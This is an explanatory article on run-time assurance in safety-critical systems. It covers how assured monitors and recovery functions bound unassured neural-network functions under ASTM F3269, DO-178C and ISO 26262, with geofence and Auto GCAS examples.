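# Safety Standards That Let Assured Monitors Carry Unassured Learned Functions

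## Assuring a system without assuring every part

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way of keeping a system safe when one of its components is too complex to verify. While the system operates, a simpler component called the safety monitor checks what the complex one is doing or where it is taking the system. If the check fails, a backup called the recovery function takes over. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly and accept the complex component with little or no verification. They developed the method in the 1990s, at first to upgrade the software of a running plant without endangering it. Interest has grown with neural networks and other learned functions, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules.

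Engineers call a component assured when they have enough evidence that it meets the rigour its role demands, and unassured otherwise. The usual method is design-time assurance, in which developers gather evidence, before anyone uses the component, that it meets its requirements. Learned functions are hard to assure this way because of the kind of evidence involved.

### Rigour and the evidence for it

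No safety regime requires the same rigour for every part. Engineers assess what would happen if a part failed, and the severity of the consequences determines how much evidence the part needs. In civil aviation, this assessment sets a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, where failure has no effect on safety. The level depends on the function and the aircraft, so the same software can need different levels in different uses. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) suggests that level D may be appropriate for systems that could make a small drone lose control, whereas loss of control would be catastrophic on an airliner.

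In that worst class, designers of commercial aircraft must address any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by flying, so regulators look closely at how developers built the system.

Road vehicles have a similar scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of the standard ISO 26262. Its letters run in the opposite order, from A, the lowest grade, to D, the highest. QM, which ranks below A, means ordinary quality management with no ASIL requirement. Engineers assign the level by judging how badly a failure could hurt somebody, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

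The software's grade then determines what work is required. For airborne software the reference is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Developers write requirements for the software, derive more detailed requirements from those, and write code to meet the detailed ones. At each step they record which requirement each item meets (traceability), and reviewers check that nothing has been left out or added. Testers write test cases from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B every decision in the code must also evaluate to both true and false, and at level A testers must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

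Structural coverage analysis helps to show that software does nothing beyond its requirements, which matters more here than measuring how thorough the testing was. If tests derived from the requirements never reach a piece of code, that code may not serve any requirement. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes the aim as showing both that things work and that "there are no surprises".

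### Where learning breaks the chain

The FAA's roadmap traces the problem with learned functions to the links between requirements. In ordinary engineering, the designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain why it follows. When a network learns its task from data, the designer has no lower-level requirements to derive, and the trained network is itself the most detailed statement of what the component should do. In the FAA's example of a large network with thousands of weights that perform basic arithmetic, no one can trace an individual weight to a higher-level requirement or show that the weights together fully cover that requirement.

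A tester could report full structural coverage of a neural network and know almost nothing about how it will behave on the next image. The code that runs a network is mostly a short routine of multiplications and additions, so a few test inputs will execute nearly all of it. Cofer judged in 2020 that neither structural coverage nor formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) could yet rule out unintended behaviour in a learned component. The FAA adds that engineers cannot properly carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways a part can go wrong and trace each one through the system, because they may not be able to identify the network's odd behaviours in advance.

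Conventional assurance methods still work for part of an AI system. The FAA separates the model, which is a mathematical function, from the hardware and software that compute it. Engineers can use conventional methods to show that a chip computes the network faithfully, but not that the network was the right function to compute. The FAA also separates learned AI, which stays fixed in operation so that each version can be assessed, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It treats assurance of learning AI as a lower-priority research topic.

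The FAA proposes extensive stress testing, but *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had already explained why testing alone would not be enough. Certification, by its account, relied on checking every possible state of a system before fielding it, which is impossible for adaptive algorithms with nearly infinite numbers of states. The study proposed moving part of the burden to a mechanism that bounds the system's behaviour while it runs.

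### Using simplicity to control complexity

An earlier form of that mechanism came from industrial control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better process and proved it in a pilot. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down. Redundant computers did not help, because the standard practice was to run copies of the same software and take the majority output. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

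The Simplex architecture allows two controllers to produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements, so they need not be identical copies. This relation is called analytic redundancy. An oxygen mask is redundant in this sense to an airliner's pressurised cabin. It is much less comfortable, but it keeps the passenger alive. Simplex also divides a plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between, which leave a margin for action. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the scheme to a vapour deposition system of the kind that chip makers use.

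In 2001 Lui Sha turned the scheme into a general principle in an article whose title became its slogan, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Slides from Purdue University with the same title, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the reasoning as a small model. Complexity breeds bugs, effort removes them, and budgets are finite. If *C* is a component's complexity (roughly, the number of steps needed to verify it) and *E* the effort spent on it, then its probability of running without failure for a time *t* is

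R(t) = e^(−kCt/E)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose a full-featured controller has complexity 10 and a basic one complexity 1, with 10 units of effort available and *kt* equal to 0.1. Put everything into the full-featured controller and its reliability is 0.90. Split the effort equally and it drops to 0.82, while the basic controller reaches 0.98. If safety depends only on the basic controller, the split is the better bargain, even though the complex part now fails more often. The arithmetic leaves out the monitor, which also costs effort and can also fail.

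Sha returned to the principle in 2008 in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, which explains it with a sorting example. Programmers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast one rearrange the list only through a small verified routine, which stops it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks that the result is in order. They also set a timer. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. The example also answers the FAA's question about why an RTA system shouldn't use the backup all the time if the backup can guarantee safety. The backup is slower, or flies less efficiently, and people want the performance.

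A sorted list is much easier to check than to produce, but a flight computer often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore has the monitor reject any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller keeps it stable, and allow the rest. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example in service. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

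The term "run-time assurance" came later. Clark and colleagues trace it to work by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, around 2002, on advanced flight control. Their own study states the switching rule precisely. Let *X_B* be the set of states from which the backup can steer the system to a safe condition and hold it there, without passing through an unsafe state on the way. Let *T* be the reaction time, the delay between recognising that a switch is necessary and completing it. During that delay the unverified controller is still in charge. So from the current state *x* the monitor works out *X_A(x, T)*, every state the system could reach under the unverified controller within *T*, and leaves that controller in place only while

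X_A(x, T) ⊂ X_B

It switches as soon as any reachable state falls outside *X_B*, or as soon as it detects a fault in the unverified controller.

A car approaching a wall illustrates the rule. Hobbs and colleagues observe that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A car with speed *v*, distance *d* to the wall and braking deceleration *a* can stop in time only if v²/2a ≤ d. For 50 metres and 8 m/s², the limit is about 28 metres per second. If the switch to braking takes time *T* and the car holds its speed meanwhile, the condition becomes vT + v²/2a ≤ d, and a half-second switch lowers the limit to about 24.6 metres per second. The monitor must account for the brakes, the distance and the worst the other controller could do in that half second. It does not depend on how that controller works, so engineers can replace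 a simple controller with a neural network and keep the monitor.

It is less clear how far this approach extends beyond braking. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. A monitor can check a steering function with a simple test based on physics, but one that could tell when a network had missed a pedestrian might have to recognise pedestrians itself. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to the mathematical model of the vehicle, and no longer holds where the real vehicle differs too much from that model.

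### Missed dangers and needless interventions

Clark and colleagues describe two kinds of monitor error. A false negative prevents a recovery the system needs and may lead to failure. A false positive causes an unnecessary switch.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Since nobody has verified the complex controller, a careful designer assumes the worst about where it might take the system during the reaction time, and so makes *X_A* large. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for computing the backup's safe region in advance can greatly underestimate it. A large *X_A* and a small safe region both reduce missed dangers, but they also make the monitor step in when nothing is wrong.

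Needless interventions can create hazards of their own. In Cofer's demonstration, a network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, while monitors using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors estimated how far off it was. Halting the aircraft at every doubt could have left it standing on a runway, so the Collins team added a command to slow down. Lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain. To provoke errors, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs but gives no rate for needless or missed interventions, so the demonstration is little help in estimating how often a fielded system would stop unnecessarily.

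A learned function still has to work well under runtime assurance (RTA), because a poor one would keep triggering the backup. Hobbs and colleagues stress that RTA should add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

The backup has to bring the system somewhere safe, and what counts as safe depends on the machine. A car or a hovering aircraft can often come to rest. Hobbs and colleagues contrast these with fixed-wing aircraft, which need a circular path clear of obstacles, and with spacecraft, which need a safe orbit. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a failure by shutting down or stopping, and fail-operational if it has to keep working.

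How much the backup must do depends on this difference. A parked car stays parked with no help from its software, but an aircraft in a holding circle needs a working controller, working sensors and fuel until it lands. In a spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues include the fuel limit in the definition of safety. The backup for a fail-operational system must therefore be a full controller, like the Boeing 777's secondary controller. Stopping is not always safe either, as the example of the aircraft on the runway shows.

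### Three standards

Standards in several industries provide for assuring a system without assuring every part. ASTM F3269 sets out how to bound the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain unassured functions, which it calls complex functions. ISO 26262 governs the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous vehicles, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use and environment.

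F3269 draws directly on this research. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard after its first edition in 2017, trace the link through Seto, Sha and the Air Force study. They say one of the standard's aims is to let manufacturers upgrade the unassured function after certification with little change to the certification, which is close to what the line manager's factory lacked in 1995.

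All three standards can give credit for how a system's parts are arranged without treating the learned part as trustworthy. They instead require the rigour of other parts. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a complex function whose job demands level A, where the components that bound it must reach level A. This approach is sound only if whatever makes the learned function fail does not also make its monitor fail.

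## ASTM F3269: run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft

F3269 lists the components of run-time assurance and sets requirements for each. ASTM is a standards body whose committees write technical standards by consensus. Its committee on unmanned aircraft approved the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, in July 2021. At that time, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones that contain unassured functions.

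In ASTM F3269, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. The 2021 edition has 32 numbered requirements, but some of its most important ideas appear elsewhere in the text. To comply, a designer derives requirements for a particular system from the standard, writes them into that system's specification, and verifies the system against the specification. None of the 32 requirements contains a threshold value or a test method, although ASTM says that "shall" statements carry the detail needed to judge compliance, including details of this kind. The designer therefore has to supply the numbers.

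A "complex function" is any software or hardware function that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, so it need not be complex. Examples include a neural network, a simple off-the-shelf autopilot whose maker will not release the source code, and a car part with a long service history but no aviation paperwork. A human can also serve as the complex function or as the recovery function. Cofer, working with the 2017 edition, equated the learned component with the complex function.

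ASTM calls the thing to be kept safe the Larger System. It is usually the aircraft, but Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the working group deliberately chose a vague name so that designers could also apply run-time assurance to a propulsion system or a sensor-processing algorithm.

### One control cycle

On a small delivery drone, for example, a neural network might steer using camera images, while a conventional controller that brakes to a hover serves as the recovery function. Several times a second, the system reads its sensors and sends a command to the motors.

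An assured input manager passes the sensor data to the assured components. Some of the data come from assured sources and some from unassured ones, such as a cheap sensor. The input manager conditions the unassured data by dropping invalid values and either forcing out-of-range values into range or marking them as out of range. It then checks all the data, assured or not, for dynamic consistency, which ASTM defines as checking independently measured variables against each other using known models of behaviour. For example, the change in the drone's position over the last second, as measured by satellite navigation, should agree with the acceleration that the inertial sensors measured.

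The examples in the 2021 text are narrower than that definition. A compass heading that arrives as a 32-bit number must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. Messages from another system must have the right format and arrive on schedule. These checks catch corrupted data, but a heading of 90 degrees passes them even if the drone's true heading is 120. The input manager may also combine several poor sensors, by voting or estimation, to produce one better reading. It must report the accuracy, precision, update rate and latency of whatever it passes on.

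The safety monitor uses these checked inputs to detect behaviour indicating that the aircraft will leave its safe state. A monitor that reacts only after the aircraft is unsafe does not comply. The monitor can watch the network's commands, the command that reaches the motors, the aircraft's motion, or any mix of these. If it watches the network's commands, they go through the input manager first. The working group was still debating this routing when Nagarajan and colleagues described the draft. In the final edition, one copy of the network's output goes through the input manager to the monitor, and another goes straight to the switch.

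The monitor must select exactly one function at any moment, either the complex function or a particular recovery function. A large system may have several monitors, such as one for position and one for height, and these may select different functions. The designer then has to add an arbitrator to resolve the conflict and a priority scheme for choosing between recovery functions. ASTM suggests choosing the recovery function with the least risky outcome but does not prescribe a scheme. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration between monitors among the problems that need more research.

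Only the monitor controls the switch, which passes on commands from one source at a time. The recovery function uses only assured data and must keep the system within its bounds. Its output must be ready when the monitor selects it, so in practice the function has to be prepared to take over in every cycle.

The monitor has to choose among the available recovery functions, and ASTM counts one as available when it is working and suited to the situation. Yet the clause on a recovery function notifying the monitor when it cannot deliver an output uses "should", which is odd for one of the 32 requirements. A more general clause probably covers this gap, since it requires the designer to ensure that failures of the assured components are detected and handled.

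### Bounds, thresholds and four scenarios

Predefined bounds are the limits within which the system remains safe. ASTM counts any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if nobody is hurt. The safety monitor trigger threshold lies inside the bounds, and the monitor must switch to a recovery function when the system reaches it. ASTM calls the space inside the threshold the nominal region and the space between the threshold and the bounds the recovery region.

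Suppose the delivery drone must stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around its permitted area. The fence is the predefined bound and the threshold is a line some distance inside it. The standard's four scenarios then look like this, each starting with the network in control in the nominal region:

- (a) The drone never reaches the threshold, and the network flies throughout.
- (b) The network flies the drone over the threshold. The recovery function takes over and the drone returns to the nominal region. Once the network's commands are acceptable again, the monitor gives control back.
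- (c) The drone crosses the threshold and the recovery function stops it short of the fence, but cannot bring it back to the nominal region, or the network keeps trying to fly at the fence. The recovery function stays in charge.
- (d) The recovery function takes over but cannot stop the drone before the fence. The run-time assurance system has failed.

Only (d) counts as a failure. In (c) the system is safe, but the mission may be over and the drone is hovering on a finite battery. The monitor must therefore also support switching from one recovery function to another, because the drone may have to stop hovering and land.

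In all three scenarios that leave the nominal region, the monitor detects the departure, so none covers a drone that crosses the threshold undetected. That case matters most if the monitor and the network can fail together. Under the standard's definitions, the flight would still be a failure once the drone crossed the fence, and the monitor would have violated its requirement to detect the danger. The scenarios also omit the opposite error, an unnecessary recovery.

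A threshold helps only against failures that take time to develop. ASTM allows for the possibility that an aircraft leaves the nominal region and fails in the same time step. This is very unlikely for a drone drifting towards a fence, but if a network can command full motor power a few metres above a crowd, there may be no recovery region wide enough to use.

### A geofence with numbers

The designer has to place the threshold far enough inside the fence for the drone to complete its recovery before reaching the fence. ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay from sensor input through detection to the end of the recovery, but gives no numbers. The numbers here are assumptions for a drone flying straight at the fence at 20 metres per second.

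If the drone begins to brake 0.5 seconds after the sensors measure its position, at 20 m/s it covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres in that time. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres, so it stops after 60 metres. If the measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the drone may be 5 metres closer to the fence than the monitor calculates, so the designer sets the threshold 65 metres inside the fence.

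This leaves no margin. If the position error is at its worst when the monitor triggers, the drone is actually 60 metres from the fence and stops exactly on it. The table shows what happens when one assumption is wrong and the threshold is unchanged.

| What is different | Distance needed to stop | Distance past the fence, at worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 m | 0 m |
| The delay is 0.8 s | 66 m | 6 m |
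| The network accelerates at 4 m/s² during the delay | 71 m | 11 m |
| A tailwind cuts braking to 3 m/s² | about 77 m | about 17 m |
| The drone is flying at 25 m/s | about 91 m | about 31 m |

The third row matters most for a learned function. The 60-metre calculation assumes that the network holds its speed during the half second before the brakes act, and nobody has verified that it will. The rule of Clark and colleagues allows for the worst the unverified controller could do before the switch is complete, which would put the threshold at 76 metres. An easier remedy would be an assured limiter on acceleration near the fence.

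In a square field 400 metres on a side, a fixed threshold 65 metres from the fence leaves a nominal region 270 metres on a side, which is 46 per cent of the field. At 10 metres per second the drone needs only 17.5 metres to stop. Adding 5 metres for position error, the threshold could be 22.5 metres from the fence, which would leave 79 per cent of the field. F3269 permits a dynamic threshold that changes with the aircraft's speed. But the monitor then has to keep recalculating it, and ASTM warns that the result may be imprecise and may need its own safety margin.

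Measurement error also causes needless interventions. With the same numbers, a drone 69 metres from the fence may measure its distance as 64 metres and brake, although it had room to continue. ASTM recommends setting the threshold so that the false alarm rate is acceptable and writing that rate into the specification. This is a "should", whereas keeping within the bounds is a "shall", so where the two conflict the designer has to accept more false alarms or improve the sensors.

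The threshold can also cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. The recovery function backs the drone away to 66 metres, the monitor returns control to the network, the network flies at the fence again, and the cycle repeats. ASTM recommends preventing this but does not prescribe a method. A common one is to set a separate threshold for returning control, so that the network gets it back only when the drone is, say, 80 metres inside the fence. ASTM does require that the switch itself not cause harmful jolts.

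### The coverage formula

A recovery function that brakes to a hover may not work in a strong wind, and a monitor that depends on satellite positioning may fail between tall buildings. The designer therefore has to work out the operating conditions in which the run-time assurance system protects the aircraft. ASTM calls these conditions the system's coverage and requires that the system be used only within them.

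The calculation starts from all the points at which the aircraft might operate. What counts as a point depends on the variables the designer chooses: Nagarajan and colleagues mention speed, control authority, field of view and sensor range. For each recovery function *i*, the designer computes the set *D_RFi* of points where design-time evidence shows that it can keep the system safe or restore the lost function. For each monitor *j*, the designer computes the set *D_Mj* of points where evidence shows that it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is the union of the recovery sets intersected with the union of the monitor sets:

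D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

A point is in the coverage if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work there. Suppose one monitor works everywhere, a hover recovery works in winds up to 10 metres per second, and a parachute works in any wind but only above 50 metres. The coverage then includes every height in winds up to 10 metres per second, but only heights above 50 metres in stronger winds. A drone flying low in a strong wind is outside the coverage, so the designer must either add a recovery function for that case or forbid the flight.

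The coverage can consist of separate regions, and an aircraft would lose protection while crossing the gap between them. The coverage map also cannot show problems that depend on a variable it leaves out, such as the sun's angle when a network misreads images in low sun. A monitor that watches the aircraft's position would still catch the consequences, but one that uses the same camera as the network might not.

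### Analysis: a monitor and a recovery that do not match

The formula is satisfied at a point if some monitor and some recovery function work there, even if the recovery function cannot deal with what the monitor detects. ASTM does not discuss this mismatch, but it is easy to construct a case in which it matters.

A fixed-wing survey drone, for example, might have to avoid flying into the ground and crossing its geofence. One monitor measures its height with a radar altimeter, and another tracks its position by satellite. The height monitor triggers a full-power climb. The fence monitor triggers a turn onto a compass heading that leads back into the permitted area. This turn controls only the heading, so the network still controls the height.

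Now the battery is low and the satellite signal is jammed. The drone cannot climb, because that needs full power, and the fence monitor cannot work without the signal. One monitor (height) and one recovery function (the turn) still work, so the formula places this point inside the coverage. But the drone is protected against neither danger. If the network lets it sink, the height monitor detects this but the drone can only turn. If the network lets it drift towards the fence, a turn would help but no working monitor detects the drift.

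The algebra shows why. An intersection of two unions is the union of all the pairwise intersections, so the formula is the same as

D_RTA = the union, over every pair (*i*, *j*), of D_RFi ∩ D_Mj

and "every pair" includes the turn paired with the height monitor. Counting only matched pairs would remove that one. It would not be enough, however, since a point could then qualify because of a good pair for the fence while nothing there protected against the ground. The safer definition works danger by danger. For each danger *h*, let *C_h* be the set of points where some monitor detects *h* and some recovery function that answers *h* is available. The true coverage is the set of points that lie in every *C_h*:

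C = C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ … ∩ C_n

On this definition the point with the low battery and the jammed signal drops out at once.

The recovery sets would exclude the mismatch if *D_RFi* contained only points where the recovery function keeps the entire aircraft safe, whatever went wrong. A turn that ignores height would then not qualify, and any recovery function in the set would suit any monitor. This reading is possible, but ASTM also admits points where a recovery function can "recover functionality", without requiring that it keep the aircraft safe there. Even under the strict reading, a monitor might miss some kinds of misbehaviour, because the text requires only that it can detect misbehaviour, not that it detect every kind.

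Other clauses would probably stop such a drone from flying. The monitor must select "a suitable Recovery Function", and the recovery function must keep the system within its bounds. Nagarajan and colleagues, describing the draft, wrote that each operating point must have a monitor capable of detecting misbehaviour "and triggering a suitable recovery function". The formula in the published edition does not express that condition. The mismatch is a weakness in the calculation more than in the standard as a whole, though the calculation is what a designer must show. The calculation's status is also a little unclear, because one of the 32 requirements is that the designer shall follow the process in the coverage section, while that section presents "one process" and says that the coverage "may be defined" by the formula.

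### How much rigour the monitor needs

The working group's rule that the assured components must match the level the function itself would have needed appears only indirectly in the standard. The standard requires the designer to develop the components to the level in the system's specification, and a safety assessment determines that level. It separately recommends that the designer assess the hazard from a failure of the complex function and set the level accordingly. Basing the monitor's rigour on the function's hazard is therefore recommended but not required, although it is hard to see what else a safety assessment would use.

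The rule makes sense because only the monitor and recovery function can prevent an accident when the unassured function fails. It also means that "assured" can stand for very different amounts of work. For ordinary drone software, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) relies on testing and consistent development processes in place of DO-178's strict tracing of requirements, because a drone failure, unlike an airliner crash, does not automatically kill people. The 2017 edition of F3269 listed an earlier version of that document as a reference, but the 2021 edition does not, so F3269 leaves open how a designer should assure the monitor for a low-risk drone.

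None of the 32 requirements sets a minimum quality for the complex function. ASTM recommends testing and validating it so that it performs as intended, and warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for poor design. The warning has a quantitative basis. Suppose the recovery function fails once in 10,000 activations. A network that triggers it once in 1,000 flight hours will cause a failed recovery about once in 10 million hours, while a network that triggers it every hour will cause one about every 10,000 hours. The quality of the unassured function therefore affects the safety of the aircraft even when the monitor and the recovery function stay the same. A regulator who wanted to use that argument would need evidence of how often the function misbehaves, which is a kind of design-time evidence. F3269 leaves room for such evidence because it allows run-time assurance either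 as an alternative to design-time assurance or in combination with it.

### Updating the function after certification

The significance section of ASTM F3269 lists easier upgrades as a benefit of the method, saying that manufacturers can upgrade the complex function with little change to its certification. No requirement specifies which changes keep the original approval valid, so this is best read as the committee's aim, and a regulator can still ask for more.

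How well the claim holds depends on which assumptions about the old function were used in the evidence. In the geofence example, the monitor watches the drone's position and speed, and the braking calculation does not depend on how the network chooses its commands, so a new network could replace the old one with little trouble. But if the designer set the threshold on the assumption that the drone never exceeds 20 metres per second, and the new network flies it at 25, the threshold is about 31 metres too close to the fence. An assured speed limit would remove that dependence, as would a dynamic threshold if the field has enough room for it.

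Monitors that inspect the network's output are harder to reuse. A monitor designed to catch the characteristic errors of one network may miss those of its replacement. A new network could also raise the false alarm rate by flying closer to the threshold, or take more computing time from a processor it shares with the monitor. Developers can check for each of these problems after an update, but that is rework, and F3269 does not list the checks.

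### What keeps the monitor separate

Engineers call two components independent if a fault in one cannot spread to the other and no shared cause can make both fail. None of the 32 requirements in the 2021 edition calls for independence between the complex function and the components that monitor it. The word appears in other contexts, for instance where ASTM allows several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft as long as they do not compete to control the same output.

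The closest the standard comes to requiring separation between the neural network and its monitor is a recommendation that the designer "should leverage the concepts of partitioning and modularity". Partitioning keeps functions on shared hardware from using each other's memory or processor time. The integration of hardware and software is outside the standard's scope, and designers may distribute the components across hardware and software modules as they wish. A manufacturer could therefore run the neural network and its monitor on one processor, powered by one battery, without violating any of the 32 requirements as written.

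Some of these requirements would still cover certain consequences of sharing a processor. If a large network left the monitor too little computing time, the designer would have to account for the delay, because the timing requirement covers every step from sensor input to the end of recovery. At 20 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second moves the drone 2 metres closer to the fence. If the shared processor crashed, the requirement to detect and handle failures of the assured components would apply, though it is not obvious what could handle the failure. The aviation practices that F3269 cites for safety assessment and software assurance may also lead the designer to separate the components, even though F3269 itself would not be the source of that separation.

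F3269 requires the monitor and the recovery function to use only data that is assured or that the input manager has checked, and the switch to take instructions only from the monitor. This blocks the most direct ways a misbehaving network could corrupt the components that supervise it, which are sending unchecked bad data to the monitor and ordering the switch to leave the network in control. In functional safety terms, the rule provides some freedom from interference through the data connections.

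Input checks give much less protection against failures with a shared cause, because checked data can still be wrong. For example, the network and the monitor might both take the drone's position from one satellite receiver, and interference might slowly shift the reported position by 30 metres. Every value is in range, arrives on time and follows smoothly from the last one. The network steers towards a place it should avoid, and the monitor calculates that the fence is still 70 metres away when the drone is already closer than its stopping distance. The recovery function uses the same position, so it would not detect the error either. A comparison with inertial sensors might reveal the drift if it were fast enough. The strict definition of dynamic consistency calls for such a comparison, whereas range and format checks alone would let the error through.

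The same problem arises even when every sensor works if the monitor relies on the network's own output. Suppose the network estimates the distance to an obstacle and the monitor checks whether that distance is large enough for the drone's speed. The input manager can reject a negative distance or one that jumps from 80 metres to 5 in a single step, but it cannot reject a steady, plausible 80 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away. The estimate passes the data rule, and the monitor bases its check on the wrong distance.

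ASTM partly addresses common-cause failure, in which one shared cause defeats both the function and its monitor, by allowing monitors to use "functionally dissimilar methods and input parameters", for example one based on radar and another on a camera. But the clause concerns several monitors within one system, and it makes dissimilarity optional. A designer who wants assurance against common-cause failure has to add that requirement to the specification.

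### The 2017 edition, and revisions since 2021

The first edition described a monitor whose sole purpose was to watch the aircraft's state relative to potential hazards. Since 2021, the designer may instead have the monitor watch the complex function's output. This makes F3269 usable for functions that do not steer the aircraft, but it also permits a monitor that evaluates a network by the network's own estimates. ASTM's redline, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows both editions side by side.

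The redline also shows a change in the definition of a complex function. The 2017 version defined it as a software function or algorithm whose effect on the aircraft was difficult to predict because of sensor precision, machine learning, the weather and other factors. The 2021 version defines it as any function, including hardware, that lacks accepted design assurance. Other terms changed too. "Pedigreed" and "non-pedigreed" components became assured and unassured, "hard limits" became predefined bounds, and "soft limits" became the trigger threshold.

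The second edition introduced coverage, the formula and its diagram in place of the first edition's detailed account of delays, which explained how to set the threshold. In the geofence example, the 2017 text would call the half second before braking the response time, which is the sum of the delays in the input manager, the monitor, the switch and the start of the recovery. It would call the 5 seconds of braking the response delay of the recovery function, and the total of 5.5 seconds the recovery time. The second edition replaced these individual definitions with the general requirement to quantify timing and moved an example to an appendix.

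ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) listed six design tenets. One was to keep the recovery function's commands as simple as practicable, which restates Sha's principle. Another was that repeated recoveries during a single mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. The 2021 requirements and recommendations include neither of these useful tenets, although the warnings about poor design and chattering partly cover the same points. The revision kept the advice to limit false alarms but dropped the reason, which was that they undermine users' confidence in the system.

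The new material on multiple monitors draws on NASA research. In slides on its autonomous aircraft work, NASA traces the creation of the first working group to its own architecture for coordinating multiple monitors. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a longer history for F3269, but agree that papers from that NASA project influenced the 2021 requirements on multiple monitors and recovery functions. The standard also grew from 9 pages to the 21 that ASTM lists for the current edition, partly through additional worked examples in the appendices, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning.

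The 2021 edition of F3269 was still the latest in May 2026, when ASTM (2026) included it in its volume of aviation standards. There was no public sign that a new edition was in preparation. An undated web page on the group responsible for F3269, ASTM's *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness*, shows proposed revisions for 8 of the group's 17 active standards, but not for F3269.

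## Ground collision avoidance and other aircraft systems built this way

F3269's first worked example is a ground collision avoidance system in which the unassured function is the pilot. ASTM acknowledges in a footnote that a licence is a form of pedigree, but a licensed pilot may still become disoriented or unconscious. The pilot flies the aircraft until impact with the ground is imminent. The system then gives control to an autopilot, which performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is no longer heading for nearby terrain. ASTM presents a generic design but notes that the US Air Force has fielded such a system on its F-16 fighters.

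### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) came out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, meaning accidents in which a crew flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness when a hard turn drains blood from the head, or may not notice the ground while concentrating on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS*, controlled flight into terrain accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

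The monitor uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of its performance and a digital terrain map stored on board. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with the ground. Hobbs and colleagues call this monitor implicit because it simulates the backup manoeuvre in flight rather than relying on a safe region computed beforehand. When the predicted path no longer clears the ground by the required margin, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

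Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Lockheed Martin's account of what appears to be the same flight, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

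### Choosing the moment to act

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists the priorities in the system's requirements, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's whole purpose. F3269, which makes only the bounds mandatory, reverses this order.

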